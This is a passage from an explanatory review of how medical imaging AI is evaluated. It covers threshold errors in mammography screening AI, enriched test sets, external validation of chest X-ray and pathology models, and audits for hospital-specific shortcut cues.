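The cancers in a selection largely determine the threshold, because the researchers set it so that the system finds a certain number of them. To match the radiologists on cancers in women aged 55 or under, the systems needed a threshold so low that they flagged up to 2.6 times as many healthy women in the full population. Using only cancers in women over 55 had a much smaller effect, probably because about 70% of the women with cancer were over 55.

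Screening programmes can make a milder version of this mistake by using data from abroad. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74, while Britain invites women aged 50 to 70. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold only on women aged 50 to 69, close to the British range, false positives in the Swedish population rose by between 26% and 37%. When they set it only on women aged 40 to 49, false positives rose by between 130% and 232%.

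Examination year affected AUROC mainly because hospitals replaced scanners and updated their software. All three systems had a higher AUROC when the cancers came from early years and the controls from late ones, and a lower AUROC with the opposite selection.

Errors in the AUROC and the threshold do not have to occur together. Combining early cancers with late controls inflated the AUROC but barely changed detection in the representative data. Leaving out the densest breasts did not significantly change the AUROC, but the resulting threshold raised false positives by 27% to 35%, which a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed.

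The density results are hard to explain fully. The threshold that matches the radiologists on all women should lie between the thresholds that match them on low-density and high-density breasts. Yet for all three systems, both subgroup thresholds raised detection, so both must have been lower than the overall threshold. Something besides density probably contributed, so the smaller shifts in the table are less trustworthy than the large ones.

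### Scanner makers

The largest errors came from applying a threshold set for one scanner maker to images from another. When a threshold set on GE images was applied to Philips images, false positives rose by more than 430% for two of the systems and by 62.9% for the third. If the right threshold falsely flagged 3 in every 100 healthy women, a 430% increase would make that about 16. When a threshold set on Philips images was applied to GE images, the systems missed cancers that a properly set threshold would have found.

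These shifts imply that the systems gave Philips images higher scores than GE images, as they did for maker B's images in the earlier invented example. The AUROC rose when all the cancers came from Philips scanners and all the controls from GE, because the scanner's effect added to the disease's, and it fell when the selection was reversed.

The selection that inflated the systems' measured performance would also have harmed patients. Its cancers all had high Philips scores, so the threshold it produced was too high for the full population, where the systems found 3.8% to 18.4% fewer cancers.

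The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the scanner from that of the region, because Östergötland used Philips equipment and the other two regions used GE. Schurz and colleagues rule out age, density and the ratio of cancers to healthy women as the main cause, since these were similar across the sites. But the AUROC also differed significantly between the two GE regions, perhaps because of scanner models, software versions or local settings.

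### The same errors in real screening programmes

The researchers in the VAI.B study chose how badly to distort the data, so their results show how large an error a given mismatch causes, but not how often it occurs in real test sets. Few developers would take all their cancer images from one maker and all their controls from another. Testing on images from a single maker is a more realistic risk, since many earlier studies did so.

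Three studies of real screening services found similar errors. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, the threshold specified in advance would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, while the service recalled 5.0%. Recalibration reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography equipment also roughly tripled recalls.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI silently at two London services in 2023, with a threshold based on data from around 2016. The AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologist to read each exam recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI ranked images as well as it had on the older data, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it flagged far too many. After about two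 weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The VAI.B result for Philips does not carry over to every product. In a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a different commercial system on 22,673 screening exams. Its scores were too low on Philips images, with a median of 3 out of 100, compared with 8 for GE and 10 for Siemens. With one threshold for all scanners, the system found 65.7% of cancers on Philips images and 90.5% each on GE and Siemens images.

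Using a separate threshold for each scanner raised the share of cancers the AI found on Philips images to 77.1%, still below the 94.3% that radiologists had found. These percentages are uncertain because there were only 35 cancers on Philips images. The researchers also had too little data to test the new thresholds on separate women.

### How long to wait for a diagnosis

The reference standard can also distort a comparison, even if the test set contains a representative group of women. Schurz and colleagues varied how soon after an exam a cancer had to be diagnosed for the exam to count as a cancer case. At a specificity of 93%, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with a 12-month period, 73% with 24 months, 54% with 36 months and 33% with 48 months. The radiologists clearly outperformed all three AI systems when the period was short, but performed similarly to the AI at 36 months.

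Short follow-up favours radiologists because many of the known cancers were found only because a radiologist spotted them and sent the woman for tests. In a study of past exams, nobody investigates a woman whom only the AI flagged. If the AI correctly flags a tumour that doctors find only two years later, a study with one-year follow-up counts the flag as a false alarm. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, addressed this by also counting cancers found at the next screening round or up to seven years later.

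Which cancers a study counts can greatly change the sensitivity it reports. In a British test on 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 91.3% for Google's AI when they counted only cancers that screening had detected. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was only 54.1%, but this was higher than the first radiologist's 43.7% over the same period.

Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months as the shortest follow-up period that avoids favouring radiologists. Their reasoning is partly circular, because it relies on the AI and the radiologists performing about equally at that point, which does not prove that the comparison is fair. A drawback of longer follow-up is that it counts some tumours that may not have been visible, or may not have existed, at screening.

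They also suggest that 12-month follow-up probably explains why an earlier review found 94% of AI systems less accurate than radiologists. Their data make this plausible, but testing it would require rescoring the systems in that review with longer follow-up.

### When an enriched set gives the right answer

The VAI.B study shows that enrichment itself need not distort measured accuracy, although the threefold exaggeration in the review that Pavlou and colleagues cite is good reason to distrust enriched sets. For 2017, the researchers compared the full cohort with a case-control subset that had all 867 cancers but only 4,334 of the healthy exams. They weighted the controls so that the ratio of cancers to healthy women matched the cohort's, with each control standing for about nine women. The subset had about an eighth as many exams as the cohort, yet its accuracy figures were very close to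 the cohort's. The researchers checked this on the radiologists' decisions, not on the AI scores.

Weighting works here because the researchers knew how many healthy women each control represented. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* gives a simple example. In a full group of patients, a test flags 30 ill people and 100 of the 400 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 30/130, or 23%. A researcher who keeps all the ill patients but only 160 of the healthy ones would expect 40 false flags. Multiplying these by 400/160, or 2.5, restores the 100 false flags and the predictive value of 23%. The paper also tested this on 1,295 patients with suspected blood clots in the leg, and the predictive value of a blood test was 0.30 in both the full group and the weighted samples.

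Both studies drew the ill and the healthy people from the same population and chose the healthy ones at random, unlike the usual case-control study. The distorted VAI.B sets also came from a single population, but the distortion came from which women the researchers picked. Smaller samples also give less precise estimates. Schurz and colleagues found similar results with one control per cancer instead of five, but the confidence intervals were wider.

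### Radiologists read an enriched set differently

Weighting also assumes that readers and software would have made the same decisions in ordinary practice. That holds for software with a fixed threshold, but people may behave differently when disease is common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 Swedish screening exams, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists reread the exams in two sessions six weeks apart, first without AI and then with it. The researchers did not tell them how many cancers to expect.

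| Who read the exams | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original ones had, but they recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women instead of 6. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. In another laboratory study, *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of exams when they had no limit, and one suggested reason is that they expected an enriched set. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested adding "catch trials" to counter the low prevalence of tumours in screening. This changed how readily people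 reported a tumour in the first of two experiments, but neither experiment showed convincingly that it made people better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

Prevalence is probably not the whole explanation for the Swedish result. If the readers had only become quicker to recall women, their ability to tell ill from healthy women would have stayed the same. Psychologists measure this ability with d′, the distance between the average ill and the average healthy person in standard deviations, assuming both groups follow a bell curve. The Swedish figures give a d′ of about 2.4 for the original screening and 1.3 for the study without AI. The study readers were different people and had no earlier images or patient histories. A better test would have the same radiologists read a low-prevalence list under the same conditions.

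The distortion also affects how useful the AI appears. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its help moved the study radiologists towards ordinary screening behaviour. With AI help, they found a net 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women than when they read the enriched list unaided. Compared with the original screening, they found 52 more cancers and recalled 47 more healthy women. Whether the AI appears to make radiologists recall more or fewer women therefore depends on which baseline a study uses.

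### The RARE25 challenge

Testing software at realistic prevalence shows how much work its false alarms would create. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on RARE25, a competition to detect early neoplasia (abnormal growth that is or may become cancer) in Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower oesophagus and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular camera checks, and most of the images show no neoplasia.

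Eleven teams submitted models for a hidden test set of 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it. The set was enriched, with neoplasia in 12% of images. To imitate routine checks, the organisers drew 1,000 samples from it, each with every image without neoplasia and one neoplasia image for every 100 of those. They ranked the teams by positive predictive value at the threshold where a model finds 90% of the neoplasia.

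The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full set. At the required sensitivity, 32% of its flags were correct on the full set but only 3.5% at 100 to 1, where no team reached 4%. The formula for positive predictive value gives nearly the same answer without resampling. A predictive value of 32% on the full set means that the model falsely flagged about 27% of normal images, and at 100 to 1 that false positive rate would make about 3.3% of its flags correct. The drop therefore comes almost entirely from the change in prevalence, and a hospital could have predicted it from the enriched result.

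Prevalence also changed which model ranked first by area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. The German team led on the full set, but a team from the University of Tokyo led at 100 to 1.

During development, the Tokyo team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 in internal validation on the public training images, which came from two Dutch centres. On a separate development set, its AUROC fell to 0.771.

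Randomly sampling fewer neoplasia images corrects the prevalence but doesn't change the mix of subtle and advanced lesions. In the example images from Jaspers and colleagues, every model detected the advanced lesions, but most models missed the very subtle ones. If subtle lesions make up a larger share of cases in routine checks than in the hidden test set, the models would find fewer than 90% of lesions at the same threshold, and even 3.5% would be too optimistic.

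## Tests at hospitals the model was not trained on

External validation is needed to measure how a model performs with another hospital's scanners, staff and records, because resampling one collection of images can change the mix of patients but not these other conditions. Two hospitals usually differ in patients, equipment and labelling at once, so a gap between internal and external AUROC is hard to explain. The most informative studies therefore change one factor at a time to find the cause of a drop.

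### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran an early test of this kind on chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained the same standard network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, holding back a fifth of the patients at each hospital for testing. They used the Indiana images only as an external test.

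Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labelling also differed, as the software at Mount Sinai counted an image as pneumonia if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

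| Trained on | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 (internal) | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at their own. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but this is weak evidence that their performance held up, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a loss of about 0.1 or a gain of more than 0.05.

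The model trained on both hospitals had by far the highest internal AUROC, 0.931, but within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Its advantage came from ranking patients from one hospital against patients from the other. Zech and colleagues showed this with a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which had an AUROC of 0.861. The rule scores this high because about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the controls did. Half the difference between those shares, added to 0.5, gives 0.86.

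The same model had the largest drop at Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but still scored the highest of the three models there. A hospital that chose the model with the smallest drop would have picked the one trained at the NIH, which lost only 0.025 but scored lowest at Indiana. The size of a drop depends as much on how inflated the internal score was as on how well the model performs elsewhere.

A small drop in AUROC can also come with a large drop in specificity. The Mount Sinai model's AUROC was only 0.046 lower at Indiana than at Mount Sinai. But when the researchers set the threshold separately for each test set to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases, specificity was 43% at Mount Sinai and 9% at Indiana. The 9% is imprecise because the Indiana test set had 39 pneumonia cases, so its threshold depends on the few lowest-scoring ones.

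### How a network recognises the hospital

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. To test this, Zech and colleagues, who trained the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe, trained a separate network to identify where each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

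The metal tokens on the scans were a strong clue, but the network could identify the source without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the corners would therefore not hide the source. The cues probably include small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

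The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the department is a useful clue to the diagnosis. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. A model that used this clue would score better in internal validation, since the test images come from the same two departments.

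### Changing the pneumonia rate on purpose

These results show that the hospital could be a shortcut, but the two hospitals also differed in many other ways. Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of pneumonia rates by drawing five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every cohort, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

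The second column in this table is calculated from the rates. It gives the AUROC of a rule that uses only the hospital an image came from.

| Pneumonia rate (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUROC from hospital alone | Model's internal AUROC | Model's AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5%, 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
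| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals in a cohort had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. The internal score rose as the rates became more unequal, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The cohorts were designed to differ only in where the cases came from, so this is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut.

The evidence that the shortcut also made the models worse at Indiana is weaker. All four models trained on unequal rates scored lower there than the balanced model, but the confidence intervals extend about 0.09 on each side and overlap heavily. The researchers tested whether each model scored higher internally than at Indiana, but not whether the models' Indiana scores differed from one another.

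### Worst-case confounding in COVID-19 models

In the most unequal of these cohorts, the hospital with little pneumonia still supplied 1% of the cases. Many early COVID-19 datasets were more extreme. In 2020, researchers reported detecting the disease very accurately from chest X-rays, often after taking the COVID-19 images from one source and the images of patients without the disease from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee describe this as near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

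Some of the usual remedies also fail under worst-case confounding. Unsupervised domain adaptation methods train a network to ignore whatever reveals an image's source. If every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every other image from elsewhere, the signs of the disease also reveal the source, so the network would learn to ignore them. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that techniques for weakening such associations fail when the association is perfect.

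The researchers built two datasets. The first imitated the data used for the published models. Its images without COVID-19 were the 112,120 NIH X-rays, and its COVID-19 images came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The second was meant to be fairer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 X-rays from one hospital with 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from several hospitals in the same regional system.

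DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on both. They report an AUROC of about 0.99 when a model was tested on the dataset it was trained on, and AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.70 when models were tested on the other dataset. The researchers describe this as losing half of the model's performance, and the Allen School writes that accuracy fell by half. However, only the margin above 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, roughly halved, falling from 0.49 to 0.26 in one case and 0.20 in the other.

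Models trained on the Valencia dataset also did much worse on the other dataset, although the researchers had expected the Valencia data to offer fewer shortcuts. Taking the images from one region did not remove the shortcuts, because the images with and without COVID-19 still came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

### Ruling out other explanations

A drop of this size does not prove that a model used shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. One was that the network was too complex and had picked up accidental patterns that a simpler model would miss. They tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features, but the drop did not shrink. Training the network to detect COVID-19 alone, instead of 15 conditions, did not reduce it either.

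In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the data had a very large effect on the results, while new network designs had a limited one. Rafferty and Rajan's experiment with seven network designs also suggests this.

Another possibility was that the model had learned real signs of COVID-19 but the second dataset defined the disease differently. Figures in scientific papers tend to show lungs with visible signs of disease. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs, which no model could identify as COVID-19. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

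This is a good test of the labels, but it does not remove every difference in case mix. Among patients with visible signs, those in published figures may have had more striking signs than those in Valencia, so harder cases could explain some of the drop.

### Swapping the markers

Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the model's output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges and laterality markers, the letters or tokens that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between images of patients with and without COVID-19.

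DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without it. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the image without the disease. For the COVID-19 image, it fell from almost 100% to about 99%, a nearly 300-fold drop in the odds. As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. For both images, swapping the markers changed the output more than at least 99% of the random swaps did.

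In another edit, the researchers moved the shoulders in a healthy image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the COVID-19 images. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, although the estimated probability stayed below 1%. These edits show that markers and positioning affect the model's output, but not how much of its AUROC depends on them.

### Shortcuts that work at both sites

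Marker styles vary between hospitals, but a network can recognise some other cues at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the projection (the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the body). The networks' AUROC was at least 0.949 in every internal and external test. If men had COVID-19 more often than women in both the internal and external data, a model could score above chance on both by recognising sex.

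The researchers also found a similar difference in patient positioning in both datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19, since half of that performance disappeared in the external test and part of the rest might come from shortcuts present in both datasets.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study does not measure the second part. A shortcut raises an external score only if the model can detect the cue at the new site and the cue predicts the disease in the same direction there. The projection data do not meet the second condition. In the first dataset, the front-to-back view, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand, made up 40% of the NIH images and 26% of the images in the COVID-19 repository. In Valencia, it made up 4.7% of the images without COVID-19 and 58.1% of those with it. A model that had learned from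 the first dataset to associate this view with the absence of COVID-19 would have made more errors in Valencia, so its external score would have been too low.

Some cues correlate with disease in the same way at almost every hospital because they reflect common medical practice. Zech and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to assign a higher probability of pneumonia to images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for their sickest patients. Such a model could perform well at other hospitals and still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows that the patient is too ill to leave the bed. As in the invented drain example, testing at more hospitals with the same routines would not expose the problem.

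### Estimating the external score by shuffling pixels

Developers often have no external data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate the external AUROC from internal data alone. It has four steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way and measure its internal AUROC.
2. Randomly shuffle the pixels within every image, with a new shuffle each time the training passes through the data. This destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of pixels at each brightness.
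3. Train a second model of the same design on the shuffled images and measure its AUROC on shuffled test images.
4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first and add 0.5, the score of a model that guesses.

The image-shuffling method assumes that anatomy looks the same at every hospital, while overall brightness and contrast depend on local scanners and settings. A model that can still find disease in shuffled images is probably using those local features. The method therefore treats any above-chance performance on shuffled images as performance that will disappear at other hospitals.

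For MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection of chest X-rays, the internal AUROC was 0.85 and the shuffled AUROC was 0.63. The estimated external AUROC is therefore 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. The paper reports 0.73, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded figures. The model's actual AUROC on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, was 0.73.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other X-ray collections, CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), lung sounds and discharge summaries. The table shows eight of their eleven comparisons.

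| Training data | External data | Internal AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimated external AUROC | Observed external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH pooled | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | Radiotherapy planning CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
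| ECGs | Second ECG collection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | Second sound collection | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the internal AUROC was 0.20 higher than the external AUROC, while the estimate was 0.04 lower. The estimate's mean absolute error across the eleven comparisons was about 0.05, and it was closer to the external AUROC than the internal score was in eight of them. The internal score was closer for models trained on CheXpert, because their AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 at other hospitals.

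The COVID-19 result fits what DeGrave and colleagues found. A network that received only scrambled pixels still had an AUROC of 0.80, so the COVID-19 and normal images in that public dataset must have differed in overall brightness or contrast. Pooling images from two hospitals did not solve the problem either. A model trained on both MIMIC-CXR and NIH images scored 0.69 on CheXpert, while the model trained on MIMIC-CXR alone scored 0.73.

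### Does only structure carry over?

The estimate assumes that brightness information is useless at other hospitals and that structural information, such as the shape of the heart, remains as useful there.

Ong Ly and colleagues tested the first assumption by scoring their shuffled models on shuffled external data. The average AUROC was 0.52, so very little of what those models had learned carried over to the external data. This supports the assumption for most of the datasets, but the AUROC for ECGs was 0.60, the highest of all.

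The method's clearest failure was also on ECGs. It predicted an external AUROC of 0.52, almost chance, but the model reached 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.79. One likely reason is that shuffling an ECG in time scrambles the heartbeat but keeps the voltages. One of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces larger voltages, so the shuffled recordings may have kept a sign of disease that the method then subtracted as if it were a shortcut. Another possibility is that a shortcut also worked on the external data, since both ECG collections used machines from the same manufacturer, Schiller. The results cannot separate these explanations.

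Brightness can also be medically ambiguous in X-rays. The researchers give the example of obesity, which changes an image's brightness and raises the risk of an enlarged heart. A model that uses brightness to detect enlarged hearts will do well where obesity and enlarged hearts occur together, and worse where they do not.

The shuffled model shows what a network can learn from brightness, but not what the original model used. When anatomy is available, a network may rely on it and ignore brightness. In that case, subtracting the shuffled model's whole lead over chance makes the estimate too low, which may have happened with CheXpert.

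The second assumption fails for shortcuts that depend on shape or position. Shuffling destroys a laterality marker or the position of the shoulders along with the lungs. If such a cue hardly changes the number of bright and dark pixels, the shuffled model will not detect it and the estimated external AUROC will be too high. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different alteration in such cases, such as covering the lungs in images used to detect pneumonia. A high estimate therefore does not show that a model is free of shortcuts, though a low one is still a useful warning.

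### Separating the scanner from the patients

The shuffling method predicts the size of a drop in performance but doesn't show which difference between hospitals caused it. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, tried to separate the causes for microscope images of breast tissue. They used four pathology foundation models, large networks pre-trained on between 170,000 and 3.1 million slides. On top of each model, they trained a small classifier to sort digitised slides into benign, atypical (abnormal but not cancer) and malignant.

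The researchers trained the models on 547 slides from a public collection called BRACS. They then tested the models on 118 slides from a hospital in Granada, Spain, which used a different make of scanner, and on 517 cases from HISTAI, a public archive from another country.

The overall AUROC for the three classes was only slightly lower at the new hospital in Granada, at 0.82 to 0.86 depending on the foundation model, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 in internal validation. But the classifiers were useless there for ruling out disease. At a threshold that caught at least 94% of atypical and malignant slides in BRACS, specificity was 0.48 to 0.53 in internal validation but 0.00 to 0.07 in Granada, where the classifiers flagged nearly every benign slide. In HISTAI, where the researchers tested one foundation model, specificity fell from 0.50 to 0.22.

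A change in prevalence could not have directly caused the drop in specificity, because specificity depends only on the benign slides. A different case mix could have, if the Granada slides were harder to classify. The researchers reweighted the BRACS results to match the mix of lesion types in Granada. This gave an expected AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 for telling benign from atypical slides, but the observed AUROC was 0.45 to 0.60, so the recorded case mix explains little of the drop.

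The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish small patches of Granada slides from patches of BRACS slides, and it did so perfectly (AUROC 1.00). It was just as accurate on patches of fat, which contain no diagnostic information. Eight years after Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, far larger networks pre-trained on slides from many centres still retained information about where an image came from.

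The researchers also found that benign slides had shifted in almost exactly the direction that separates the two hospitals in the models' internal features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both directions come from comparing the same two sets of slides and would tend to agree whatever the cause. The result for fat is more convincing because it shows a difference between the hospitals that is unrelated to lesions.

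If differences in image acquisition caused the whole problem, removing them should restore specificity. The researchers tried several corrections. Matching the average and spread of the Granada features to those from BRACS raised specificity by only 0.03 to 0.05 for three of the four foundation models. For the fourth, specificity rose from 0.00 to 0.45, but sensitivity fell to 0.87. Standardising the colours of the images gave mixed results in Granada and lowered specificity in HISTAI from 0.22 to 0.15.

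Image acquisition is therefore the best-supported explanation, but not a complete one. Granada had only 50 benign and 15 atypical slides, and reweighting could not account for unrecorded differences. The corrections may also have been too crude to remove every difference between the hospitals.

Choosing a new threshold using 100 local slides did not fix the classifiers' performance either. Specificity was still only 0.23 to 0.45 at 90% sensitivity. Unlike the AI in the London screening services, the classifiers could no longer reliably rank benign and atypical slides, and changing the threshold does not change the ranking.

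### When an external score goes up

The same study found the opposite on one task. The classifiers were much better in Granada than in BRACS at telling atypical ductal hyperplasia (an overgrowth of abnormal cells in the milk ducts) from ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer still confined to the ducts). Their AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 in Granada and 0.67 to 0.70 in BRACS.

The test was probably easier in Granada. BRACS labels a slide by its most severe lesion, so a slide labelled as carcinoma often also contains atypical tissue. In Granada, a pathologist had chosen slides that each contained a single type of lesion. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the atypical BRACS slides only with carcinoma slides that had no marked atypical tissue, the AUROC on BRACS rose to between 0.76 and 0.79. The Granada figure comes from 26 slides, but it shows how selecting clear cases can give an excellent external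 score to a model that fails on other tasks at the same hospital.

### What a drop proves, and what its absence proves

A drop larger than chance would explain proves that the internal score does not reliably predict performance on the new test set, but it does not prove that the model used a shortcut or that the new hospital is responsible. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays collected at the same institution over overlapping periods, and its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. The lung CT models of Ong Ly and colleagues likewise fell from 0.95 to 0.66 on scans from a radiotherapy department in the same group of hospitals.

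To attribute a drop in performance to a shortcut, researchers need a second experiment that changes the suspected cue and keeps other things the same, as the experiments that equalized pneumonia rates and swapped markers did. Relabelling and reweighting also help, but they work by ruling out other explanations, so an explanation that wasn't tested could still account for the drop.

When performance does not drop, the result is harder to interpret. It can mean that the model relies on signs of disease, but it can also mean that both hospitals share the shortcut, that the external cases were easier, or that the test set was too small to reveal a loss. A stable AUROC also does not guarantee that the old threshold still works, as results from the London screening services showed.

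To check whether a pneumonia model relies on the portable-scanner shortcut, a developer needs to test it at a hospital that X-rays ill and healthy patients on the same machines. Similarly, the COVID-19 researchers in Physics World recommend that each hospital contributing training data include patients both with and without the disease, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

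## Audits that look for shortcuts in models and datasets

Audits look for shortcuts directly instead of inferring them from a drop in a model's score at a new hospital. Auditors can compare a model's scores on images with and without a suspected cue, or train a network to predict something the images should not reveal. They can also examine a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, and check public benchmarks for duplicate images or for classes collected from different sources.

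### Chest drains and hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for the chest-drain shortcut in a network trained to detect pneumothorax on the NIH chest X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one.

A single score hides this gap. In the NIH test set, 1,692 of the 2,665 images with a pneumothorax (63%) show a drain. If auditors compare the cases with and without drains to the same controls, the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, about 0.88, which looks respectable.

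Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. One label, such as pneumothorax, covers several subgroups of patients, and a model can do badly on one of them unnoticed because nobody recorded the subgroups. In the earlier cancer example, the team knew each cancer's stage, so they could calculate sensitivity by stage. If the cases had been labelled only "cancer" or "no cancer", even a very large test set would not have revealed the problem. The NIH labels don't include drains, so a separate project had to mark them by hand in 3,709 images with a pneumothorax.

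### The drain test on a newer model

Pedersen and colleagues repeated the test on MedCLIP, which was pre-trained on both chest X-rays and written reports. They kept its image encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028.

The small gap is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers also divided the controls by whether they had a drain, which hides the shortcut. If 10% of controls have a drain, the invented model that detects only drains has an AUROC of 0.95 for cases with a drain and 0.45 for cases without one, when both groups are compared with all the controls. If each group is compared only with controls that match it on drains, every comparison is a tie and both scores are 0.50. In the NIH test set, about half of all case-control pairs have a drain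 in only one of the two images, and the two reported scores leave out all of those pairs.

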